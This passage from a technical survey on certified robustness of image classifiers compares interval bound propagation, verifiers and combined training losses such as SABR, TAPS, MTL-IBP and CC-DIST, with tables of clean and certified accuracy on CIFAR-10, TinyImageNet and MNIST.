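| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

Smoothing reversed the paradox at the two small radii, but IBP with ordinary gradients still performed best at the large ones. Smoothing may not be the only cause of the reversal, because the PGPE runs, unlike the others, started from a PGD-trained network. However, PGPE made IBP training worse in every setting, so the different start was not a general advantage.

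PGPE takes too much computation for larger networks. For these, Balauca and colleagues average ordinary gradients at a few perturbed weights, a method called RGS. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, RGS raised certified accuracy with CROWN from 53.16% to 54.91%, while IBP reached 45.36%. The smoothing theorem explains this gain less well because, as Balauca and colleagues acknowledge, an average of gradients misses the jumps. In the CROWN example, it would give a slope of +0.84, which still points the wrong way. CROWN also beat IBP on the CIFAR-10 network without smoothing, so that network did not show the paradox.

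### What interval analysis can express

Better optimisation would not help if no network were both accurate and easy to bound. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove a limit of this kind in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. Their example uses three points on a line, with −2 and 2 labelled negative and 0 labelled positive. No ReLU network of any size lets IBP certify all three points at every radius below 1, half the distance between neighbouring points.

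1. A network that is robust at every such radius is negative just below −1 and positive just above it, so by continuity its output at −1 is exactly 0. The same holds at 1.
2. Whenever a ReLU network gives the same output at two inputs, some interval strictly between them has an IBP range that contains that output. This is the main theorem, which they prove by working through the operations that make up a network.
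3. So there is an interval [a, b] strictly inside (−1, 1) whose IBP range contains 0. It fits inside a perturbation set of radius below 1 around the point 0, and IBP cannot certify that set.

This result is compatible with the universal approximation theorem of Baader and colleagues, which states that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain and any error δ, some ReLU network has IBP ranges within δ of the function's true range on every box. The function 1 − |x| separates the three points, and at a radius of 0.9 its output is always at least 0.1 from zero. A network with δ = 0.05 would therefore let IBP certify all three points at that radius. As the radius approaches 1, the required δ approaches zero, so each radius below 1 has a network that works, but no single network works for all of them.

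The approximation theorem implies that, for an adversarially trained network, there is another network that computes nearly the same function and that IBP can certify almost as well as a complete verifier could certify the original. The theorem puts no limit on the size of this second network and gives no method for training it. The proof places bumps on a grid over the input space, and a grid with just three positions for each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 input values would have 3³⁰⁷² points.

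Mirman and colleagues also consider a simple dataset of points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, and networks with one hidden layer that output exactly 1 or −1 at those points. IBP cannot certify such a network at radius α if there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, which means nine or more points for α = 0.5. Yet a network with one hidden layer can actually be robust on any number of these points.

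Tighter relaxations remove some of these limits. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) ask which piecewise linear functions can be computed by a network that a given relaxation bounds exactly on every box. For functions of one input, IBP can bound such a network exactly if the function is monotonic, and CROWN-style relaxations with a fixed lower bound can also do so if it is convex. With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails for max(x, y), whatever network computes it. For example, when both inputs lie in [0, 1], it gives the network y + ReLU(x − y) an upper bound of 1.5, although evaluating the function at the corner x = y = 1 gives the true maximum of 1.

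This failure to give exact bounds on every box does not rule out high certified accuracy, because a certificate needs only a bound above zero on one box. It still shows that relaxing neurons one at a time loses information that no choice of weights can fully restore.

### How training on relaxations can reduce robustness

Training for provability can also make a network less robust to actual attacks, because the verified loss penalises outputs that no allowed input can produce. In the opening example, the IBP step changed a function that was already robust everywhere, only because the bound was loose. In a classifier, the relaxed set of outputs can cross a decision boundary that is already correct, and training then moves that boundary.

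De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared adversarial training with four relaxation-based methods under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the best relaxation-based network had an error rate up to 25 percentage points higher than the adversarially trained network on clean images and up to 15 points higher under attack. On MNIST with ℓ∞ perturbations, the relaxation-based networks were more robust. AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples, so part of the measured gap under attack could come from examples it missed on the adversarially trained networks.

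A second experiment removes that doubt. Small networks learned to separate points on two concentric spheres, and the attacker could move each point only along a fixed set of directions, which a line search can check almost exhaustively. Robust error was still up to 45 percentage points higher after training with the DeepZ relaxation than after adversarial training. In further tests, the gap grew with the radius of the attack and shrank when the spheres were further apart.

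The changes that widened the gap also increased the number of unstable neurons during training, and De Bartolomeis and colleagues propose that this increase caused the widening. Their evidence is a correlation, since they could not change the number of unstable neurons while holding everything else fixed. They also tested only losses built from relaxations, not losses that combine bounds with attacks.

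## Verification experiments on adversarially trained networks

The most direct way to measure how adversarial training affects provable robustness is to train a network on attacked inputs, with no provable bounds in the loss, and then run a verifier on it. Certified accuracies in such experiments have ranged from about 0% to over 90% for the same dataset and radius. Network size explains part of this range, and small additions to the training loss explain much of the rest.

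### Exact distances for a very small network

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) computed the distance to the nearest adversarial example before and after adversarial training, to avoid relying on attacks alone. They used a fully connected MNIST classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons and 97% accuracy, and trained a second version with the PGD method of Mądry and colleagues. For ten test images and each of the nine wrong labels, they found a first adversarial example with an attack. They then used Reluplex, the complete verifier of Katz and colleagues, in a binary search for closer ones until they knew the smallest distance to within 0.001.

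Reluplex finished on both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network for 35 of the 90 pairs of image and wrong label. Across these pairs, adversarial training raised the average ℓ∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Reluplex proved that no closer adversarial examples exist, so no future attack can overturn this result. But the distance shrank for 7 of the 35 pairs, by 12.8% on average. The 35 pairs are also not a random sample, since Reluplex could not solve nearly all the missing pairs on the ordinary network.

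The adversarially trained network was much easier to verify. Reluplex finished 81 of its 90 pairs, compared with 38 for the ordinary network. Under the ℓ1 norm, it finished 64 compared with 6. Carlini and colleagues suspected that the adversarially trained network relied less on the nonlinearity of its ReLUs, so they counted how many neurons switched on or off between each image and its adversarial example. They found no significant difference between the networks. However, this count compares only two points, and a neuron can be unstable elsewhere in the perturbation set.

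### Verifying a whole test set

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, verified larger networks by turning each question into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take an unstable ReLU with input v and output y, where v lies between l < 0 and u > 0. The program gives it a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

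y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ ua, y ≤ v − l(1 − a)

The constraints force y = 0 when a = 0 and y = v when a = 1. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, they become the triangle relaxation.

A stable ReLU needs no binary variable, so tighter bounds on ReLU inputs leave fewer cases to search by showing that more ReLUs are stable. Tjeng and colleagues first bounded every neuron with interval arithmetic, then solved slower linear programs only for neurons that these bounds could not show to be stable.

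The verification experiments covered two PGD-trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. One network had two hidden layers of 200 neurons, and the verifier reached a result for all 10,000 test images in an average of 3.7 seconds each. The network's exact robust accuracy was 90.26%, slightly below the 90.97% estimated using PGD. The other was a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs. The verifier certified 92.79% of the images and found 4.21% to be misclassified or vulnerable, which left 3.00% undecided.

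Tjeng and colleagues also verified a network with the same convolutional architecture that had been through certified training. Verification took 3.5 seconds per image, compared with 136 for the PGD-trained network, and an average of 121 ReLUs were possibly unstable, compared with 546. The certified-training network's robust accuracy was 95.62%. The PGD-trained network's is between 92.79% and 95.79%, so it could be slightly more robust or a few points less. Verification time depended more on the number of possibly unstable ReLUs than on the total number. For example, a certified-training network with 48,064 ReLUs, of which 312 were possibly unstable, took only 46 seconds per image.

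### The same network with and without adversarial training

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) provides the cleanest comparison of adversarial and ordinary training. All the MNIST networks in the table have two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact verifier is from Tjeng and colleagues and has an hour per image. The last column shows results from the triangle relaxation, using linear programs to compute every neuron's bounds.

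| Training and test radius | Accuracy under PGD | Certified by exact verifier | Certified by triangle relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 79.63% | 51.33% | 34.30% |
| PGD, 0.03 | 95.83% | 94.22% | 89.96% |
| Ordinary, 0.05 | 46.63% | 5.96% | 2.05% |
| PGD, 0.05 | 93.94% | 88.62% | 76.71% |
| PGD, 0.1 | 84.14% | 65.63% | 38.41% |
| Certified training, 0.1 | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% |

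Adversarial training raised certified accuracy by 43 percentage points at ε = 0.03 and by 83 points at ε = 0.05. Part of the gain came because the PGD-trained network was easier to verify. At ε = 0.03, its accuracy under attack exceeded its certified accuracy by less than 2 points, compared with 28 points for the ordinary network.

The gap widens at larger radii, even though each PGD-trained network in the table was trained at the radius used to test it. At ε = 0.1, the gap is 18.5 points after PGD training and about 1 point after certified training. So this network is easier to verify after adversarial training than after ordinary training, but harder than after certified training.

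Salman and colleagues mainly asked whether better relaxations could close such gaps. They proved that a large family of fast verifiers, including several that look quite different mathematically, can never give better bounds than the best relaxation that treats each layer separately. For ReLU networks, this is the triangle relaxation. Computing it exactly took over 22 CPU-years and improved the results only modestly. At ε = 0.1, it certified 38.41% of images for the PGD-trained network, compared with 28.66% for a fast approximation.

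This barrier does not apply to branch and bound. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also gets past it with a tighter relaxation of single neurons, which substantially improved verification in its experiments.

### Penalising unstable ReLUs

If unstable ReLUs make verification slow, training can discourage them. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, added a penalty for each ReLU to the adversarial loss. With l and u as the computed bounds on the neuron's input, the penalty is

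−tanh(1 + lu)

The product lu is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable. The penalty is −0.999 for the range [1, 3], 0 for [−1, 1] and 0.995 for [−2, 2]. The penalty is smooth, whereas a direct count of unstable neurons would give no useful gradient. But it flattens out for wide ranges. At [−3, 3] its slope with respect to lu is less than a millionth of its maximum, so it acts mainly on neurons that are fairly close to stable.

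The penalty uses provable bounds on the hidden neurons, computed with interval arithmetic, while the classification loss still comes only from the attack.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on MNIST at ε = 0.1, using the same 4,804-ReLU architecture and verifier as Tjeng and colleagues. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

| Training | Unstable ReLUs | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy | Average solving time |
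|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples alone | 1,518 | 95.04% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| Add an L1 penalty on the weights | 505 | 95.25% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| Set very small weights to zero | 503 | 95.38% | 89.13% | 12 s |
| Remove ReLUs that rarely switch | 278 | 95.12% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| Add the ReLU-stability penalty | 101 | 95.13% | 94.33% | 0.5 s |

Verifying the first network was so slow that Xiao and colleagues tested only 100 images, allowing up to an hour for each. The verifier certified 19 and found 4 misclassified or vulnerable, leaving 77 undecided. The other rows cover all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 120 seconds each.

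Accuracy under attack hardly changes from row to row, so certified accuracy rises almost entirely because the networks are easier to verify. Most of the increase comes from the L1 penalty, which makes the verifier's problem smaller by pushing many weights towards zero. The stability penalty adds less than 3 points of certified accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 0.26 points, but it makes solving 13 times faster.

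Tjeng and colleagues trained both of their PGD networks with an L1 penalty, so the certified accuracies of over 90% do not come from adversarial training alone. Sparse weights may also explain why Reluplex did better on the adversarially trained network. Adversarial training resembles L1 regularisation in a linear model, and Xiao and colleagues note that adversarially trained deep networks often have many sparse layers too. In their own network, however, the sparsity from adversarial training alone was not enough for efficient verification.

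The stability penalty had a larger downside on CIFAR-10. The comparison networks already used the L1 penalty and both kinds of pruning.

| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, without stability penalty | 64.64% | 51.58% | 45.53% | 22 s |
| 2/255, with stability penalty | 61.12% | 49.92% | 45.93% | 14 s |
| 8/255, without stability penalty | 50.69% | 31.28% | 7.09% | 83 s |
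| 8/255, with stability penalty | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% | 22 s |

At ε = 8/255, the penalty nearly tripled certified accuracy, from 7.09% to 20.27%, but it may have made the network less robust. The verifier found adversarial examples that PGD had missed, which showed that the penalised network's true robust accuracy is at most 22.74%. The true robust accuracy of the network trained without the penalty could be as high as 31.28%.

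Larger networks were harder to verify even with the stability penalty. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a six-layer network had slightly higher accuracy under PGD than the small one (93.25% against 92.05%), but the verifier certified 59.60% of images for the larger network, compared with 80.68% for the small one. The comparison is not exact, because the larger network was trained with looser interval bounds and verified on only 1,000 images.

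### Larger networks and current verifiers

Current benchmarks use even larger networks. Mao and colleagues trained CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network, with PGD and with EDAC, a variant of adversarial training designed to generalise better to new inputs. They used AutoAttack to measure accuracy under attack, then ran MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier.

| Dataset and radius | PGD, clean | PGD, under attack | EDAC, clean | EDAC, under attack |
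|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.97% | 99.58% | 98.95% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 99.51% | 95.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 89.18% | 72.42% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.71% | 35.93% | 78.95% | 42.48% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 46.79% | 33.16% |

Mao and colleagues list the certified accuracy of all ten networks as "≈ 0", meaning the verifier certified none of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. Running the verifier for 1,000 seconds on each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, one after another, would take almost four months.

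Ten images are a small sample. If the verifier could certify 26% of a test set, it would fail on all ten images in a random sample about one time in twenty. All ten networks gave the same result, which makes such a high share less likely, but the networks for each dataset were tested on the same few images.

A timeout is not evidence that a network is fragile. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the PGD-trained network's true robust accuracy could be close to 72.41% or far below it. An IBP-trained network in the same benchmark has a certified accuracy of 55.99%, so the PGD-trained network could be up to 16 points more robust than that one, or considerably less.

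Among three networks trained on PGD examples and tested on MNIST at ε = 0.1, the larger networks had a wider gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. A network with 200 hidden neurons had 84% accuracy under attack and 66% certified accuracy. The figures were 95% and 19% for a network with 4,804 ReLUs, and 99% and about 0% for CNN7. The verifiers, time limits and attacks differed, so these figures do not isolate the effect of size. They are compatible with the gains that Salman and colleagues found, because adversarial training can greatly increase the number of inputs that a verifier certifies on a small network, while on a larger one the verifier runs out of time before it can confirm any gain.

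Verifiers have improved a lot since the early experiments. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, each by proof or counterexample. α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with fast linear bounds computed on a GPU. Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

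Some of these problems involve small PGD-trained networks. One is a vision transformer for CIFAR-10 with at most 76,000 parameters, tested at ε = 1/255. Others are text classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. The transformer benchmark excludes images for which PGD found an adversarial example and images that a simple CROWN-like method could easily certify, so the share of problems solved is not the network's certified accuracy.

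Current verifiers can run out of time even on networks trained to be provably robust. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks trained with both attacks and IBP bounds, on which α,β-CROWN reached a 1,000-second limit for 2,994 of 60,000 test images. The worst case was a widened CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, with 14.33% of images undecided.

The competition also includes networks rewritten by ReluSplitter, a tool that turns stable ReLUs into unstable ones without changing the function the network computes. Any extra timeouts therefore come only from harder proofs.

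## Training objectives that combine attacks with provable bounds

Adversarially trained networks are hard to certify, while IBP-trained networks are less accurate on clean inputs. Combined objectives use an attack and provable bounds in the same training step. The best now reach about 80% clean and 65% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

### Early combinations

MixTrain, an early method from 2018, saved computation by computing verified bounds for only a random sample of the training inputs. It also adjusted the balance between accuracy and verified robustness during training.

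COLT, which Balunović and Vechev published in 2020, moved the attack inside the network. It trains in stages, one layer at a time:

1. Freeze the early layers and use the DeepZ relaxation to compute a region that contains everything they can output for the allowed inputs.
2. Search that region for the point where the remaining layers have the highest loss.
3. Train the remaining layers on that point, then freeze one more layer and repeat.

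The region also contains points that no allowed input can produce, so the later layers learn to tolerate the relaxation's errors as well as real attacks. COLT did well at small radii but poorly at large ones. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert et al., 2022) reports that COLT's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.5% at 2/255, compared with 52.9% for IBP, but 27.5% at 8/255, compared with 35.0% for IBP.

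### SABR: bounds on a small box around the attack

Müller and colleagues proposed SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), which trains all layers together. It runs IBP on a small box around an attacked input instead of on the whole perturbation set. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the size of the box:

1. Run PGD on the input x to get x_adv.
2. Set the half-width of the box to τ = λε.
3. Move x_adv to the nearest point x′ within ε − τ of x, so that the box fits inside the perturbation set.
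4. Run IBP on the box of half-width τ around x′ and train on the resulting loss.

L_SABR = L_IBP(x′, t, τ)

As λ approaches 0, the box shrinks to a point and the loss becomes the adversarial loss. At λ = 1, the box is the whole perturbation set and the loss is the ordinary IBP loss.

The two-neuron network that IBP failed to certify shows why a small box helps. Its margin is 5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [−2, 2]. The true minimum is 1, but IBP gives a lower bound of −3 over the whole input set. If the attack finds the worst input, (2, 2), and λ = 0.1, each input in SABR's box lies in [1.6, 2], so x₁ + x₂ is at least 3.2 and the second neuron is always off. IBP then returns the exact minimum of 1, and the loss is 0.31. The bound stays exact up to λ = 0.5. For larger λ, the box includes points where the second neuron is on, and at λ = 0.75 the bound is −1 and the loss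 is 1.31.

In a deep network, shrinking the box can reduce IBP's error more than proportionally. In measurements by Müller and colleagues, most linear layers multiplied the widths of the ranges by between 10 and 100. A ReLU layer narrows the ranges, multiplying their average width by the fraction of neurons that are on when the box is very small, and by a half when it is very large. If the centres of the ranges follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, these factors are about 2% and 50%. Müller and colleagues also prove that the average output width grows faster than linearly with the input width whenever the centres are skewed towards negative values, as they are in trained networks.

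SABR networks also have far fewer unstable ReLUs than adversarially trained ones. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP bounds left 65.5% of neurons unstable in a PGD-trained network, 3.7% in a SABR network and 1.2% in an IBP-trained one. Müller and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of each training loss and the clean loss, which is 1 when the two gradients point the same way. The average similarity was 0.81 for SABR and 0.56 for IBP, so a SABR step conflicts less with clean accuracy.

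### TAPS: bounds for the first layers, an attack for the rest

TAPS keeps COLT's idea of attacking inside the network but drops the stages. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, split the network into a feature extractor and a classifier f_C, and train both at once:

1. Run IBP through the feature extractor to get a box [l, u] of possible features.
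2. For each wrong class i, run PGD inside this box to find the features ẑ that most favour class i over the true class t.
3. Put the resulting score differences into the cross-entropy formula.

L_TAPS = ln(1 + Σ exp(max over ẑ in [l, u] of [f_C(ẑ)_i − f_C(ẑ)_t])), summed over the wrong classes i

IBP overestimates the range of features, while PGD can miss the worst point in that range, so the two errors partly cancel. Running a separate attack for each class serves the same purpose as in BETA, but computation grows with the number of classes.

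The hard part is training the feature extractor. The attack's result ẑ depends on the ends of the box, but PGD provides no useful derivative for that dependence. If ẑ passed its gradient to an end of the box only when it lay exactly on that end, most gradients would be zero, and a tiny shift of the box could switch them on or off. Mao and colleagues instead define a substitute derivative that fades with distance. For the lower end l of one feature's range it is

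max(0, 1 − (ẑ − l)/(c(u − l))), with c = 0.5

and the upper end has a mirror-image version. For a feature with the range [0, 4] and an attack at ẑ = 1, the lower end gets half of the gradient and the upper end gets none.

The full training loss is L_TAPS · L_IBP. By the product rule, each loss's gradient is weighted by the value of the other loss. When an input's IBP loss is much higher than its TAPS loss, the update mostly follows the TAPS gradient. The STAPS variant starts from SABR's small box instead of the whole perturbation set.

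Mao and colleagues used a small network to measure how far each training loss was from the worst-case loss. SABR's average error was a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was a fifth of SABR's. But TAPS cannot correct errors that IBP makes in the layers before the split. In the two-neuron network, IBP's bounds allow both hidden neurons to reach 4 at once, so an exact attack on the output layer still gives a margin of −3.

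### Interpolating between the two losses

De Palma and colleagues argued that the details of such schemes matter less than having one setting that moves the loss smoothly from the adversarial loss to the verified loss. They call a family of losses L_α expressive if it meets three conditions:

- L_α equals the adversarial loss at α = 0 and the verified loss at α = 1.
- It lies between the two for every α from 0 to 1.
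- It is continuous and increases with α.

SABR meets this definition with α = λ. To test the idea, De Palma and colleagues built three simple expressive losses from an attack and IBP bounds. L_adv is the adversarial loss, L_IBP is the verified loss, z_adv is the vector of margins at the attacked input, and z_IBP is the vector of lower bounds on the margins.

- **MTL-IBP** averages the losses: (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_IBP
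- **CC-IBP** averages the margins, then computes the cross-entropy of (1 − α)·z_adv + α·z_IBP
- **Exp-IBP** averages the logarithms of the losses, which gives L_adv^(1−α) · L_IBP^α

Suppose an input has an adversarial loss of 0.3 and an IBP loss of 5. With α = 0.01, MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.347. The table shows all three losses for this input in a two-class problem.

| α | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
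|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.01 | 0.316 | 0.347 | 0.309 |
| 0.1 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 0.397 |
| 0.5 | 2.10 | 2.65 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

De Palma and colleagues prove that, for cross-entropy, the MTL-IBP loss is never below the other two. The same α also gives the bounds different influence on training in each method. In MTL-IBP, the gradient of the IBP loss has a weight of α, which is 0.01 in the second row. In Exp-IBP, the weight is α times the ratio of the combined loss to the IBP loss, or 0.0006. In CC-IBP, the gradient with respect to the margin bound is about a quarter as large as in MTL-IBP. An α that works for one method can therefore be far too large or too small for another.

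The radius grows from 0 to its target over the first part of training, while α stays constant. The gradual increase keeps the IBP loss stable. For most datasets, the attack is a single step from a random start, with a step size large enough to reach the edge of the perturbation set.

### Unsound losses, sound certificates

The MTL-IBP loss of 0.347 does not certify the input, because the worst-case loss could be anywhere between 0.3 and 5. A verified loss of 0.347 would certify it, since that is below the threshold of 0.693. A combined loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss only if α is large enough, and the required value is unknown during training.

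In the two-neuron network, the true worst-case loss is 0.31, but the combined loss can fall below it if the attack stops early at (1, 1). The adversarial loss at that point is 0.05 and the IBP loss is 3.05, so MTL-IBP with α = 0.01 gives 0.08. SABR with λ = 0.1 gives 0.07 because its box around (1, 1) does not contain the worst input. TAPS can also underestimate the worst-case loss when PGD misses the worst features in the box.

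A badly chosen training loss can reduce the number of images that the verifier certifies, but it can't make a certificate false, because the verifier covers the whole perturbation set and does not use x_adv, α or λ. The verifier has to be stronger than IBP, so Müller and colleagues and De Palma and colleagues used branch and bound.

### Results for the combined losses

The table lists clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The last three rows are from experiments by De Palma and colleagues, and the others are the best results they found in earlier papers.

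| Training loss | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 68.06% / 56.18% | 48.94% / 34.97% | 25.40% / 19.92% |
| COLT | 78.4% / 60.5% | 51.70% / 27.50% | – |
| SABR | 79.89% / 63.28% | 52.38% / 35.13% | 28.97% / 21.36% |
| STAPS | 79.76% / 62.98% | 52.82% / 34.65% | 28.98% / 22.16% |
| CC-IBP | 80.09% / 63.78% | 53.71% / 35.27% | 38.61% / 26.39% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 53.35% / 35.44% | 37.56% / 26.09% |
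| Exp-IBP | 80.61% / 61.65% | 53.97% / 35.04% | 38.71% / 26.18% |

At 2/255, every combined loss beats IBP by at least 4 points of certified accuracy and 10 points of clean accuracy. At 8/255, the gain in certified accuracy is less than half a point, and most of the benefit is in clean accuracy. SortNet, an architecture designed to be robust without IBP, does better at this radius, with 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy.

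Tuning explains most of the three simple losses' large advantage over SABR on TinyImageNet. When De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR themselves, it reached 38.68% clean and 25.85% certified accuracy, as listed in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026). This supports their claim that the exact form of the loss matters little. It also means that small differences in the table are weak evidence, especially since researchers in this field usually tune on the test set. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) also re-tuned methods independently in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* and found that recent advances were smaller than reported.

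The rest of the training procedure can matter more than the loss. Fan and Li (2021) had already tried MTL-IBP's formula with α = 0.5 as a baseline, in a stage-by-stage procedure like COLT's. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP certified 26.22% of images for their network. With the same α, De Palma and colleagues got 34.61%. They attribute the improvement to training all layers together and to better initialisation and regularisation.

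### What happens as the bound term weakens

Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with λ from 1 down to 0.0125 and tested the first 1,000 test images with three verifiers. At λ = 1, which is plain IBP training, all three certified about the same number of images. As λ fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, but certified accuracy depended on the verifier:

- With IBP, it fell quickly, even though IBP had supplied the bounds during training.
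- With DeepPoly, it fell more slowly.
- With MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, it first rose and then fell.

Certified accuracy rises and then falls as the bound term is weakened because weakening it has two opposing effects. The network can classify more images correctly and robustly, which raises the limit on its certified accuracy, but its robustness becomes harder to prove. A strong verifier can handle some of that extra difficulty, so at first it certifies more images. Eventually the proofs become too hard even for branch and bound, and certified accuracy collapses towards the near-zero level of adversarial training. The best strength for the bound term therefore depends on the verifier, with better verifiers allowing a weaker term.

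De Palma and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied α. Clean accuracy fell steadily as α rose, while certified accuracy under branch and bound often peaked at an intermediate α. At a radius of 8/255, the best trade-off was near α = 0.5 for all three losses. At 2/255, it was near 0.01 for CC-IBP, between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, and near 0.1 for Exp-IBP, which was extremely sensitive to the exact value. This order matches the worked example, where MTL-IBP pulled on the bounds most strongly and Exp-IBP least. Larger radii need a larger α because branch and bound is less effective at those radii.

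The original experiments on larger datasets used too large an α. On ImageNet64, which is ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, De Palma and colleagues ran branch and bound only on networks trained with α of at least 0.05, because verification was slow. They suspected smaller values would do better. De Palma later cut α for CC-IBP from 0.05 to 0.005, which raised clean accuracy from 19.62% to 25.94% and certified accuracy from 11.87% to 13.69%.

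### Whether a closer approximation helps

SABR and TAPS were both motivated by the idea that a training loss closer to the true worst case should give a better network. De Palma and colleagues tested this on a held-out part of the CIFAR-10 training set. They could not compute the worst-case loss exactly, so they used a tight upper bound obtained by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin. They trained networks with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR at several values of α, and looked for the network with the lowest sum of clean loss and branch-and-bound loss.

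The best network was often not the one whose training loss was closest to the branch-and-bound loss. At 2/255, the best networks had training losses above the branch-and-bound loss, and therefore above the true worst-case loss, while at 8/255 their training losses were below the branch-and-bound loss. The branch-and-bound figures come from only 100 images, but the result at 2/255 is hard to reconcile with the idea that a training loss should approximate the worst-case loss as closely as possible. A training loss that is too high can still help by making the network easier to verify, which the worst-case loss does not measure.

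Training with a bound term does not always reduce empirical robustness. In later work, De Palma and colleagues tuned Exp-IBP, an expressive loss, for accuracy under attack instead of certified accuracy. In some settings it matched or beat training with five-step PGD while using only single-step attacks. With shallower networks and longer training, even pure IBP beat ten-step PGD at large radii on CIFAR-10.

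### CC-DIST: copying a robust teacher's features

Adversarially trained networks can also serve as teachers in certified training. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to imitate a trained teacher network. De Palma's method, CC-DIST, first trains a teacher with ten-step PGD. It then trains a student with the same architecture on the CC-IBP loss plus a term that pulls the student's features (the values just before the last layer) towards the teacher's.

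Write h(x′) for the student's features at a perturbed input and h_T(x) for the teacher's features at the clean one. The ideal term would be the largest squared distance between them:

max over x′ in C(x) of ‖h(x′) − h_T(x)‖²

Like the worst-case loss, this is too hard to compute, but an attack gives a lower bound and IBP gives an upper bound. CC-DIST interpolates between them with the same α as CC-IBP. For each feature, it moves both ends of the student's IBP range towards the value at the attacked input, then takes the larger of the two ends' squared distances from the teacher's value.

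For example, suppose a feature is 1 in the teacher and 0.8 in the student at the attacked input, with an IBP range of [0, 3]. With α = 0.01, the range shrinks to [0.792, 0.822] and the penalty is 0.208², or about 0.04. With α = 0.5, it shrinks only to [0.4, 1.9] and the penalty is 0.81. CC-DIST adds these penalties over all w features and multiplies the sum by 5/w.

De Palma trained CC-IBP and CC-DIST networks six times each. The table shows average accuracies.

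| Dataset and radius | CC-IBP, clean | CC-DIST, clean | CC-IBP, certified | CC-DIST, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

The 95% confidence intervals overlap only for certified accuracy at 8/255. The other gains are small but unlikely to be due to chance.

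The teachers were hard to certify. On the first 500 test images, the verifier certified 1.2% for the CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255 and 64.4% for its student. For TinyImageNet, it certified 17.4% for the teacher and 32.6% for the student. The CTBENCH benchmark tested only ten images per adversarially trained network, which is too few to rule out a certified share as large as 17.4%.

The student's certified accuracy depends on the teacher's robustness. With a teacher trained on clean images, a CIFAR-10 student at 2/255 kept its clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy fell from 64.60% to 62.52%, below the 63.50% of CC-IBP without a teacher. A teacher with higher clean accuracy does not always produce a better student. On TinyImageNet, De Palma tried a teacher with a different architecture that had 50.90% clean accuracy instead of 47.18%, and the student's certified accuracy fell from 27.40% to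 26.09%.

### AD-CERT: copying a robust teacher's predictions

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the teacher's predicted probabilities instead of its features. Their method, AD-CERT, takes the MTL-IBP formula and replaces the adversarial loss:

(1 − α)·KL(P_T(x) ‖ P_S(x_adv)) + α·L_IBP

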